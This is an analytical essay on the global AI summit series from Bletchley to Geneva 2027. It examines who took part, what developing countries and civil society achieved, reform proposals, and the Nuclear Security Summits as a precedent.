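There is no sign that the letter changed the declaration. The declaration covers bias, privacy and employment, but negotiations had begun about two months before the letter. The critics are more likely to have influenced the chair's summary, because some of them took part in the summit and the summary records that participants wanted current harms tackled with as much energy as frontier risks.

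The Seoul summit was much smaller. The UK Government lists only nine academic and civil-society bodies there. None was a union, and none came from Africa or Latin America.

### The public consultation before Paris

The French consulted the public online before their summit. From 16 September to 4 November 2024, people could propose ways of making AI useful to society or vote for, against or neutral on other people's proposals, according to *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). The consultation drew 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes per person.

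The analysts accepted 502 of the proposals and sorted them by votes. A proposal counted as popular if more than 60% of votes were in favour, and as controversial if fewer than 60% were in favour and more than 15% were against. They then applied stricter cut-offs to pick out the clearest cases and grouped similar proposals. This left 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

Of the popular ideas, monitoring the spread of AI and keeping it under human control had the most proposals, with 34. People also liked common global ethics, reports on AI modelled on climate change reports, and limiting AI to specific uses. They disagreed about whether to stop using AI altogether and whether to spend money making it free for as many people as possible.

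The organisers promised to pass the results to the summit's working groups early enough to affect the statement, but it is hard to find a sentence in it that the public changed. Some of the popular ideas appear there, such as limiting AI's environmental impact and preparing for its effects on jobs, but the French had chosen most of these subjects before the consultation opened. The statement's first priority is wider access to AI, on which participants were divided, and it leaves out loss of control, which worried many of them.

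Because the participants were self-selected, the results also do not show what the public as a whole thought. They are more useful as a collection of ideas than as an opinion poll.

The Future Society, a think tank, ran a parallel consultation of more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* calls the whole exercise a first for a global AI summit. Civil-society groups also sat on the French working groups. However, CSIS found that at the summit itself, people outside industry and investment "seemed to be having an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

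CSIS reports that many of the groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed by the Paris declaration. They complained that leaders had neglected the dangers of frontier AI, whereas the 2023 letter had criticised Sunak for paying those dangers too much attention. Inviting more civil society groups can therefore still leave fewer of them satisfied, depending on which ones the host listens to.

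### New Delhi: open doors, closed plenary

The New Delhi summit was open to anyone who registered, and had 793 public events. Gupta (2026) found in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that government bodies were involved in about 40% of the sessions and multinational companies and industry associations in another 35%, leaving roughly a quarter for everyone else.

Gupta, who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, objected most to the leaders' plenary and the chief executives' round table, because labour leaders, human-rights defenders and marginalised communities had no platform of comparable prestige. He was criticising the programme the day before the summit opened, but later accounts support his criticism. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers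 did not let civil society attend on 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Ordinary visitors could not get in that day either.

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) describes strong engagement with civil society as "woefully absent from the start". That is too sweeping if it means that civil society was not present. Hickok and colleagues, from an Indian law university and an international digital rights network, brought together more than 400 people at their own side event. The Indian government had also set up expert groups and approved consultations abroad. One consultation, held in Buenos Aires in October 2025, nearly four months before the summit, was meant to produce recommendations for it (Global Network Initiative's *Official India AI Impact Pre-Summit event at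 CELE*).

These consultations came early enough to matter, but there was no set procedure for turning contributions into wording. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but still largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. The declaration twice endorses a "multistakeholder" approach, involving companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. It does not mention human rights, which many of these groups had wanted most.

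Some campaigners wonder whether the summits are worth their time. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, asks "Should we even engage?" in *Reframing Impact*, published about a month before the New Delhi summit. It thinks campaigns against particular data centres or for national laws may achieve more. But a summit can be useful even to critics who have no influence on the text. The institute points out that Bletchley, which focused on future catastrophes, ended up provoking a heated debate about existing harms.

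### Workers

Workers' organisations have been the least represented group. They were missing from the official attendee lists for Bletchley and Seoul. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, complained in 2023 that AI was already affecting who got hired and fired, but that "working people have yet to be given a seat at the table".

Work was one of the five subjects of the Paris summit, and the expert consultation included unions. The summit also produced a pledge that covers data enrichment workers, who label examples and check outputs so that developers can train their models. Many live in developing countries. The pledge drew on existing guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, according to the organisation's *The AI Action Summit*. This is the best evidence that anyone outside government got worker protections into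 a summit document. But the Partnership on AI is not a union, and the pledge was separate from the statement that governments endorsed.

The New Delhi declaration treats workers mainly as people who need training. In it, governments take note of principles for "reskilling" and a workforce development playbook. The declaration does not cover dismissal by algorithm, the first example in the 2023 letter, or what workers should be able to refuse or negotiate. Many governments asked for skills, which is reasonable, but a union would probably have asked for more.

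### Academics

A few academics have had far more influence than any campaigner. Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition came out for the Seoul summit, as Verdict reported. The UK Government said the ministers' session there included 30 countries, the EU and the UN, all of which were taking part in the report. Leaders at Seoul wrote that they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", according to the text published by the Australian Department of Industry.

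This is a limited success, judged by whether it changed the text. The report could not recommend policies, and governments were free to ignore it, as they did in the Paris and New Delhi texts.

Researchers who study AI's effects on society have mostly had to settle for attending the summits. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a panel in New Delhi with Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and the journalist Karen Hao. It was the summit's only all-women panel, and the organisers scheduled it for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Alanoca and Okolo note that academics and campaigners have responded by turning their side events into more formal gatherings, such as the Global South AI Research Colloquium and AI Safety Connect.

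### How many developing countries took part

There is no agreed list of developing countries. The rough count below covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific. It leaves out Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Arab Gulf monarchies, as well as China, which builds its own frontier models.

| Official list | All countries | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | Asia and Pacific | Developing countries in total |
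|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley guest list, with the host | 28 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Bletchley session on safety testing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul participants | 20 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 27 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| New Delhi endorsers, list in Belgrade | 87 | 12 | 10 | 17 | 39 |

The two rows of zeros matter most. Developing countries attended the larger meetings at Bletchley and Seoul but had no part in the smaller ones, where leaders met. Ten countries, none of them developing, and the EU endorsed the Seoul leaders' declaration, in which they recognised that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI" and promised to include a wide range of international stakeholders.

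The Seoul lists also differ. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria are among the countries that endorsed the ministerial statement but are not listed as participants. Either the participant list is incomplete or these governments endorsed the statement without attending.

No comparable guest list is available for Paris. The best figure comes from the Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, which says Australia joined over 90 other countries there.

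The number of developing countries rose almost fivefold between Bletchley and New Delhi, but their share grew more slowly, from 29% to 45%, because many European governments also joined. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) gives the share from the Global South, a loose term for the developing world, as 75% and the share from the Global North as 35%. These add up to 110%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

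African governments were less involved than the total suggests. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, an African digital-policy organisation, found that only two African heads of state came to New Delhi, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. She counts 11 African endorsers. The list published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 12, fewer than a quarter of Africa's 54 states. Nigeria and South Africa are missing, and so is Togo, although it sent a minister. Nalwoga suggests that the organisers consulted African countries too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities. Some governments may also have been slow to endorse.

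Sending people to summits is expensive, and Nalwoga cites lack of money as one reason African governments take part irregularly. Dates can also make attendance harder. Nelson pointed out that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The Geneva summit will bring high prices and visa problems, and Hickok and colleagues expect attendance from poorer countries to drop unless someone makes a special effort.

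### What their governments asked for

Developing countries repeatedly asked for computing power, control over data, systems that work in local languages, skills, and a share in making the rules, though they did not arrive with a common list of demands. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, combined several of these requests when he said that Africa must own its data, build its own digital infrastructure and "define its own rules" (The Secretariat's *Africa's Vision For AI Adoption Is Marred By Structural Challenges*). Delegates from Ghana and Uganda went to New Delhi looking for partnerships, according to ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit*.

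Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was the most combative. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) reports that he told the New Delhi summit a handful of conglomerates were appropriating the data of citizens, companies and public bodies without giving equivalent value in return. He also wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, a position the BRICS group of large emerging economies had supported in 2025 under Brazil's presidency.

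| Request | What reached a summit text | Money or machines |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | New Delhi: cheaper access to "AI resources", with a voluntary charter | No shared computing power; India is expanding its own |
| Control over data | New Delhi: the word "data" does not appear | Small grants from Current AI, including for tools that keep Indigenous data local |
| Local languages | Seoul: testing should consider "cultural and linguistic diversity"; New Delhi: a promise by companies, outside the declaration | Current AI grants for datasets in African languages |
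| Skills | Seoul: joint research and training, "including with developing countries"; New Delhi: voluntary principles and a playbook | No common fund in the texts |
| A share in rule-making | Seoul: encourages developing countries to take part; Paris: supports a UN dialogue and panel; New Delhi: respects "national sovereignty" | Does not apply |

The summit texts reflected requests on skills and access most, probably because richer governments could endorse them without giving anything up. Requests that would have shifted power or money were reflected less. Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, found that the New Delhi declaration did little to resolve how countries would close the gaps in infrastructure, computing power and capital.

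Most of the money that did arrive came from elsewhere and went to a few places. Current AI, the foundation launched in Paris, has the clearest mandate to help, but its first grants totalled only $3.2 million. The investments announced in New Delhi exceeded $200 billion, and the largest were for data centres in India. India is also aiming for 100,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, by the end of 2026, according to Singh and colleagues. Neither those data centres nor the GPUs give Kenya or Bolivia any computing power. Even a country that gets a data centre may have no say over who uses it, which is why Research ICT Africa wants to track whether the money serves the public.

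Some of the requests also conflict. After criticising the power of large technology companies, Lula met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and talked about attracting data centres to Brazil. A government can want both investment and better terms without being hypocritical, but competing for the investment makes it harder to insist on the terms.

### Does India speak for the Global South?

India presented itself as the summit series' first host from the Global South, and Modi said that developing countries should create AI as well as consume it. Like Singh and colleagues, African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in the global AI race* (2026) was favourable, and described African leaders presenting the continent as a strategic partner with its own voice on regulation. Rwanda co-chaired the working group on skills in the preparations for the summit.

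India passed the hardest of the three tests. It chose the subjects and oversaw the draft, and diffusion became the theme of a text that most of the world's large powers endorsed. It is less clear whether other developing countries also changed the text.

Brazil's experience suggests that they often did not. The declaration mentions neither the United Nations nor multilateralism, the principle that states make rules together. It calls for "multistakeholder engagement" instead. James Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist quoted by Dias, feared that large technology companies and major states would then settle matters between themselves, with the Global South as "consumer and data supplier". Civil-society groups had welcomed the wording, but it was a defeat for Brazil's government, or at least for the policy it had brought to New Delhi. Lula reportedly hesitated before endorsing the declaration.

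Rafael Zanatta, who runs the Brazilian non-profit Data Privacy Brasil, thought India's industrial policy was "very much aligned with what the US wants". His view has some basis, since India joined the American-led Pax Silica that week and Brazil was not part of it. Leaving out the UN also suited the US, although nobody has shown that India did so at American request.

Some Latin American campaigners had mixed views of the summit. *AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the regional digital rights group Derechos Digitales, criticises the declaration for promoting AI on the Silicon Valley model and for treating data centres only as a problem of energy efficiency. But the group welcomed the agreements that Brazil and India signed, and the chance for organisations from developing countries to coordinate. It also credited the declaration with referring to multilateral processes already under way, which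 is a generous reading of the phrase "existing international and other initiatives".

The AI Now Institute doubts that anyone can speak for the Global South as a whole. Rwanda, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates compete with India for the same investors, and India sells software platforms to other developing countries. This seems right to me. India gave more attention than any previous host to the developing world's shared interest in access. But it had no mandate to negotiate for other countries, and its own interests prevailed where they differed from theirs, as they did from Brazil's over the UN.

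### A small group or a wide one

The British had defended a small summit from the start. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that Bletchley would begin with a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil-society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". UKTN reported that Matt Clifford told people not to expect a summit on the scale of the UN climate conferences.

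There is a good argument for keeping the summits small. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, so an agreement among them could cover nearly all of those models. Each additional government brings its own priorities and may object to wording the others accept. A small group can also more easily hold confidential discussions, such as how a model might help someone make a pathogen.

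Having fewer participants makes the result less legitimate, because governments are deciding matters that affect people they do not represent. The British government told Parliament that the 28 governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration represented most of the world's population and economy. That is true, but India and China alone account for more than a third of humanity, and around 165 UN member states were not among the 28.

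Smaller groups of governments did not always agree on stronger texts. At Seoul, the ten countries in the leaders' declaration said nothing about thresholds for severe risk, while the 27 in the ministerial statement, nine of them developing countries by the count above, undertook to help define them. The governments at Bletchley did agree on a much stronger warning than the far larger number in New Delhi, but the Indian hosts had chosen a different subject and the American government had changed, so the number of countries cannot fully explain the difference.

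Countries without frontier developers also have a strong case for being included, because they still bear the risks. A pathogen designed with an AI model would not stay in the country that built the model, and a hospital in Dakar can suffer a cyber attack as easily as one in London. Research ICT Africa adds harms that discussions of frontier risk tend to overlook, such as targeted hate and damage to elections. Developing countries also supply minerals, land, water and labour for AI, as the AI Now Institute points out, so it is misleading to think of them only as future users.

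They may also know things that the small group does not. A negotiator from one of the ten countries in the leaders' session at Seoul, for example, is unlikely to notice that a safeguard fails in Hausa.

Bearing a risk gives a government a much better claim to help decide how much risk is tolerable than to design a test for biological weapons. How much risk to tolerate is a question of values, and the answer affects the government's citizens, whereas most governments would probably be content to leave test design to specialists. One option is to separate the two kinds of decision, which is roughly the idea behind proposals for two tracks of participants. But the countries with frontier developers would then have to accept a limit they had not set alone, and so far they have not agreed on one even among themselves.

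## A series without a treaty or a secretariat

A host can invite few participants or many because the series has no membership rules. The AI summits are an informal international institution, meaning that governments meet repeatedly about a shared subject, and expect to keep meeting, without a treaty or a permanent office. The G7 and the G20 are the best-known examples, and the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 also had no secretariat.

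| Form | What it rests on | Who prepares the next meeting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| International organisation | A founding treaty, paying members and permanent staff | Its secretariat | The OECD |
| Treaty body | A treaty on one subject, whose parties meet to carry it out | The treaty's secretariat | The annual UN climate conference |
| Informal institution | Political agreement and habit | The next host | The AI summits |
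| One-off conference | A single invitation | Nobody | Bletchley, if no government had offered to host again |

Normally the organisation comes first and the summits follow. Governments agreed a climate convention, for example, which created a secretariat that organises the yearly conferences. The AI summits began without a convention or a secretariat, so any permanent office would have to grow out of the existing meetings. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) call this a "reverse" path in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. It is quick and cheap at the start, but they expect more complex negotiations later if governments decide they need an office.

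A government can't join or leave a series that has no treaty or secretariat. The United States rejected the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi one a year later, with no procedure for coming back. China likewise had no rule to appeal to when the organisers of the Seoul summit invited it only to the ministers' meeting.

### Five decisions at four summits

Somebody still has to settle who hosts, whom to invite, what to discuss, who keeps the records and how often to meet.

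| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Britain, at its own initiative | South Korea with Britain, agreed at Bletchley | France, agreed at Bletchley | India, the co-chair in Paris |
| Invitations | Britain, to 27 other countries and the EU | The hosts, to much the same circle | France, to more than 90 countries | India, which also let the public register |
| Agenda | Misuse and loss of control | Safety, with innovation and inclusivity | Five tracks chosen by France | Seven working groups chosen by India |
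| Records | British government | Host governments | French government | Indian government |
| Time since the last summit | None before it | 6½ months | 8½ months | 12 months |

The hosts have so far been volunteers. Albert Rösti expressed Switzerland's interest at the Paris summit, and the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, announced its plan in June 2025. By the following January it had prepared the event in close collaboration with India and secured the money, but it left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin then announced in New Delhi that Geneva would be next. He said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host (Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026)). It is unclear who in New Delhi made the decision, or whether any other country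 had offered to host.

The host has also decided whom to invite. Velasco and colleagues write that the Seoul summit had the same participants as Bletchley and the same format, with a ministers' day and a smaller leaders' session. This is roughly right, although Mexico, which endorsed the ministers' statement at Seoul, is not on their list of Bletchley guests. They also write that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. New Delhi, which took place after they wrote, fits this pattern at least as well as the earlier summits.

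Nobody keeps records for the whole series. Each host publishes its own texts, and the British were still adding names to the companies' Seoul commitments more than eight months after that summit. The lack of a central record is probably one reason the counts of endorsers for Paris and New Delhi vary so much. A secretariat would have kept one dated list, and could also have tracked whether governments and companies kept their promises. Some offshoots of the summits, such as the International AI Safety Report and the Trusted AI Commons, do have secretariats.

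Each gap between summits has been longer than the last, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. The British wanted a short first gap, of six months, so that the science would not go out of date. That reason still holds because AI has not slowed down, but six months is very little time for a host to organise an event for thousands of people.

### The Oxford proposal

The most detailed plan for reform is a memo by Velasco and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Its cover is dated January 2025, but Oxford's page gives the date as 3 February, a week before the Paris summit opened and far too late to change the summit.

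The thirty authors included Yoshua Bengio, two employees of Google DeepMind, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Another author, Henry de Zoete, advised the British prime minister on AI until July 2024 and was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for Seoul. Organisers of earlier summits also took part in a workshop for the project. According to the memo, not every author agreed with every recommendation.

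The paper proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, defined almost as the British had defined frontier AI. The paper listed the EU and fifteen countries as possible members, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but none from Africa or Latin America. The membership criteria could include a country's AI capabilities, its concentration of experts, its regulation, and whether it has legal authority over leading developers. The developers would also take part, if necessary as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover the use of AI in the public interest. The paper recommended that governments put their political effort into Track 1, which would produce any declaration.

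Four further changes would connect one summit to the next:

- **A troika.** The past, present and next hosts would plan together under an agenda covering several years. A committee of Track 1 members would set that track's agenda, and the host would set the agenda for Track 2.
- **A small semi-permanent team.** Some staff would stay on from summit to summit, while each host added its own people.
- **Earlier selection of hosts.** Hosting would rotate between regions. Track 1 countries in the region could bid, and the core group would choose between them two years ahead.
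- **Interim meetings.** Summits would be annual, with a smaller meeting of ministers and technical experts in between to review the science and check progress on earlier promises.

#### Why add structure?

Velasco and colleagues considered the first two summits a success and gave part of the credit to their loose form, but they worried about relying on it again. Later hosts might not match Britain's expertise in advanced AI or its ability to organise a complicated event quickly. Other forums on AI were multiplying, so leaders' attention could wander and the summits' subject could drift. And if each host's team breaks up after its summit, nobody is responsible for keeping track of what governments agreed.

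They stopped short of recommending a full secretariat, which would need funding and long negotiations. Its location would also matter. The OECD, for example, provides the secretariat for the Global Partnership on AI, but China is not an OECD member and might not trust an office there. At the other extreme, the G7 has a small administrative team that changes with every presidency. This keeps it flexible, but records are patchy and knowledge is lost.

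#### The risk to political will

The memo also contains the case against more structure. It concedes that finding the right structure is a smaller problem than "securing the sustained political will" to set up and empower any lasting institution. More structure could reduce that will. Prime ministers and presidents put time and prestige into a summit partly because they can shape it. If a committee has fixed the main subject two years earlier, the host has less influence over the summit and less reason to telephone other leaders and ask them to come. The guests may also stay away if they feel too constrained by formal rules.

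The New Delhi summit supports this objection. India was free to run it as it chose, and the summit attracted more than twenty heads of state or government and the longest list of endorsers in the series. But France had the same freedom and let the Seoul pledge on thresholds lapse, which supports the original concern.

The Oxford plan would probably have made the pledge slightly more likely to survive, and it would have required almost no political will. A permanent team could have put the unfinished work in front of the French organisers in the summer of 2024, and a troika would have given South Korea a say in the programme. Neither could have made France want the discussion, but France would have had to drop the subject openly in front of the governments that had agreed to it, which is more embarrassing than leaving it out.

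The core track is a much bigger request because the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on an agenda for several years, and Washington rejects global governance of AI. The authors also acknowledge that a separate track could create artificial divisions between advanced AI and everything else. They answer that the most capable systems present unusual risks and that no other forum is devoted to them. In late 2026 there still seems to be no other official forum that is, which makes the core track the most valuable part of the plan, though also the hardest to get.

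### What the hosts have adopted

| Proposal | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Core track on advanced AI | Not adopted. New Delhi had seven working groups, and Geneva has two themes for all participants |
| Troika | Partly. Successive hosts have cooperated in pairs, but have announced no group of three |
| Semi-permanent team | No sign of one. The Swiss government is preparing Geneva with its own staff |
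| Hosts chosen two years ahead | Partly. The host for 2028 was public in February 2026, but Switzerland had only sixteen months' notice |
| Bids and a vote by core members | No sign of either |
| Annual summits with interim ministers' meetings | Not adopted. Open consultations fill the longer gap before Geneva |

The memo may not explain even the partial matches, because hosts were cooperating before it was written. Britain worked with South Korea on the Seoul summit, and India helped prepare the Paris one. These partnerships partly serve the purpose of a troika, but the outgoing host passes on only its own priorities. India took up France's interest in wider access, but the thresholds had already been lost in the handover from South Korea to France.

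Switzerland is also an awkward case for the Oxford plan. The suggested Track 1 members include the United Arab Emirates but not Switzerland, so Switzerland could not have bid to host under it. Yet the plan favors neutral venues, which would make it easier for rival AI powers to attend, and Geneva is one of the most obvious.

### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its official name is the Geneva AI Summit, with no theme word such as "Safety", "Action" or "Impact". Swiss officials chose the name to suggest inclusivity and neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026).

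The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but in the English text it applies only to the use of AI, although some of the most serious dangers discussed at Bletchley could arise while a company is still developing a model. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the second priority as covering development too. According to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, the government says it has left the framework open enough to take account of new developments.

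In June 2025 the Federal Council also wanted to use the summit to highlight international law and fundamental rights, but the priorities it published fourteen months later include neither.

Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations, helps to shape the programme and has to persuade important people to come. Rösti's environment and transport ministry leads the work within the administration, together with the foreign and economics ministries. Gianotti's experience at CERN is unusually relevant because many governments pay for shared scientific equipment there. But CERN has a treaty, a budget and permanent staff, and she will have none of these to hold the summit's participants together.

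The Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million francs. In 2025 it assumed that the summit would need no extra state money because existing budgets, partners and sponsors would cover the cost. It now promises that sponsors' contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The rule is sensible, but the announcement does not specify who will enforce it, and sponsors could still gain in other ways, such as by meeting ministers.

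A host can also have commercial aims without sponsors. At a business forum in Bern in September 2026, Rösti described the main goal as showing that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He assigned "innovation" mainly to Swiss companies and researchers, and "trust" to the state. He included international cooperation under trust because no country can answer the open questions about AI regulation alone.

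#### Pressure from parliament

The "Road to Geneva", a series of preparatory events, is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. People consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) repeatedly asked the organisers to be transparent about how they set the agenda, select participants and turn contributions into outcomes. Because the summits have no membership rules, each host can settle these matters in private.

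In the autumn of 2026 the Swiss Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and fourteen other members of parliament put forward a motion on the summit. They wanted the government to use it to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement on controlling the severe risks of particularly capable AI. In November the government opposed the motion, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

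A separate motion has supporters in every parliamentary group. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October that members from all groups wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who backs the motion, says it calls for more ambition and enough money to support it. He says the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*). He wants countries to negotiate rules for the most dangerous AI in Geneva, as they do in Basel for the largest banks, and an independent Swiss laboratory to test models.

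So the government is willing to be more ambitious, but not to commit to a treaty process. This is the memo's dilemma in practice. A summit that sought a treaty could achieve more than any before it if it succeeded, but it would also give the United States, and probably some other governments, a strong reason to stay away.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN had already held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society were due to spend two days discussing how to regulate a technology that changes faster than its rules, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). La Télé reported several thousand participants from more than 170 countries, almost twice as many countries as had endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

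The two forums differ most in who can take part. The Dialogue belongs to the United Nations, so no host government can exclude any of the 193 member states. Those states also gave the Dialogue its mandate, when the General Assembly called for it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Each AI summit has only the mandate that its host gives itself and its guests accept by attending. This makes the Dialogue more legitimate but harder to focus, since it has to deal with whatever matters to the whole membership. Like the summits, it cannot impose rules on anyone.

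Whether the summits duplicate the UN Dialogue depends on what they discuss. Bletchley's subject was narrow, so it overlapped little with the UN's work. Velasco and colleagues wanted to keep that division of labour, with the summits concentrating on advanced AI and passing what they learned to the Dialogue. They also suggested coordinating the two schedules.

Since then, the summits have moved towards subjects the UN works on. Rösti told the Dialogue that one of Switzerland's themes for 2027 would be how every country, including developing countries, can take part in AI. The Dialogue is at least as good a place to discuss that, since far more developing countries attend it. UN News introduced the Dialogue by asking whether AI could benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm". The risk of such harm was central at Bletchley but absent from the New Delhi declaration.

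Rösti also gently criticised the UN. Speaking for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year, he called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports. He said the UN should set an example in its own practices. The summits have an advantage in this respect, at least for companies, which have used them to make public promises in their own names.

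The summits' other advantage is American support. The United States is critical of the UN's dialogue, while China would rather work through the UN. Having two forums gives each power a setting it prefers, which may justify some repetition. That repetition is harder on poorer countries than on the hosts, because a ministry that can afford to send only one delegation abroad has to choose between the UN meeting, where it has a right to a seat, and the summit, which the chief executives attend.

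## The Nuclear Security Summits as a precedent

Like the AI summits, the four Nuclear Security Summits, held in Washington (2010), Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016), had no founding treaty or permanent office. But governments made specific promises at them, such as giving up a stock of bomb-grade uranium by a certain date, and most reported at the next summit on what they had done.

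### Keeping material from terrorists

Barack Obama proposed the first summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009. He wanted to keep terrorists from getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without one of them. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, a much higher share of that isotope than in the fuel of an ordinary power station.

In *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), Laura Holgate, the American sherpa, explains the reasoning. A terrorist group could not build the large and expensive plant needed to make either material. But if it stole enough, it could probably make a crude bomb, since it would not need a small or reliable one and could deliver it by truck. The best defence is therefore to guard the material or get rid of it. At one point more than 50 countries had some, often in civilian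 research centres, and many did not guard it well.

Arms control, by contrast, limits the weapons that governments themselves hold, usually through treaties between rivals. The organisers of the nuclear summits asked no country to give up weapons and tried to leave disarmament to other forums, where the arguments had become bitter. Countries with and without nuclear weapons could agree that terrorists should not have them. But each government regarded guarding its nuclear material as its own business, and there were no binding international rules or inspections to check how well it did so.

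### From promise to progress report

The routine had five steps, most of which *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) describes in a review for the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security:

1. Between summits, the leaders' sherpas met to negotiate the communiqué, the joint text of the next summit. Governments also used these meetings to find partners for joint promises.
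2. The leaders adopted the communiqué by consensus, so one country could hold up a sentence. In 2012 a dispute over disarmament prevented agreement until the final days before the summit, according to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*.
3. Leaders brought "house gifts", which were public promises about what their own countries would do, or in some cases had just done. A country might ratify a treaty, convert a reactor to safer fuel or open a training centre.
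4. From 2012, groups of willing countries also offered "gift baskets", joint promises that did not need everybody's consent. Some had only three signatories, while one of the largest had 35.
5. At the next summit, governments submitted progress reports. These were voluntary, and governments had refused to use a common form.

| Summit | Countries | National promises | Gift baskets | Progress reports |
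|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2010 | 47 | 70+ | None | None |
| Seoul, 2012 | 53 | 100+ | 13 | 49 |
| The Hague, 2014 | 53 | 100+ | 14 | 49 |
| Washington, 2016 | 52 | 100+ | 12 | 51 |

The figure for 2010 is uncertain, because Cann and colleagues give 60 house gifts in their text but more than 70 promises in their chart. More than half of the gift baskets in 2014 were updates of those from 2012, so countries were adding to their earlier promises on the same subject.

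Ukraine's house gift at the first summit, in April 2010, was a promise to remove all its highly enriched uranium by 2012. It finished removing the uranium in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Two years later, Russia seized Crimea. Cann and colleagues argue that the fighting would have made theft more likely if the uranium had still been there, which is hard to dispute.

### Results

Between the first summit and early 2016, countries removed or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues put it at 22 in July 2018. By then South America, South-East Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe had no highly enriched uranium left.

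Sources differ on how many countries gave up all their highly enriched uranium. Cann and colleagues give twelve in their text, but their chart lists only ten, four of which did not take part in the summits. The later review lists 14, including Ghana, which finished in August 2017. The organisers had already claimed removals from 14 countries and Taiwan on the Nuclear Security Summit website in March 2016, probably because they included places that had given up only part of their stock.

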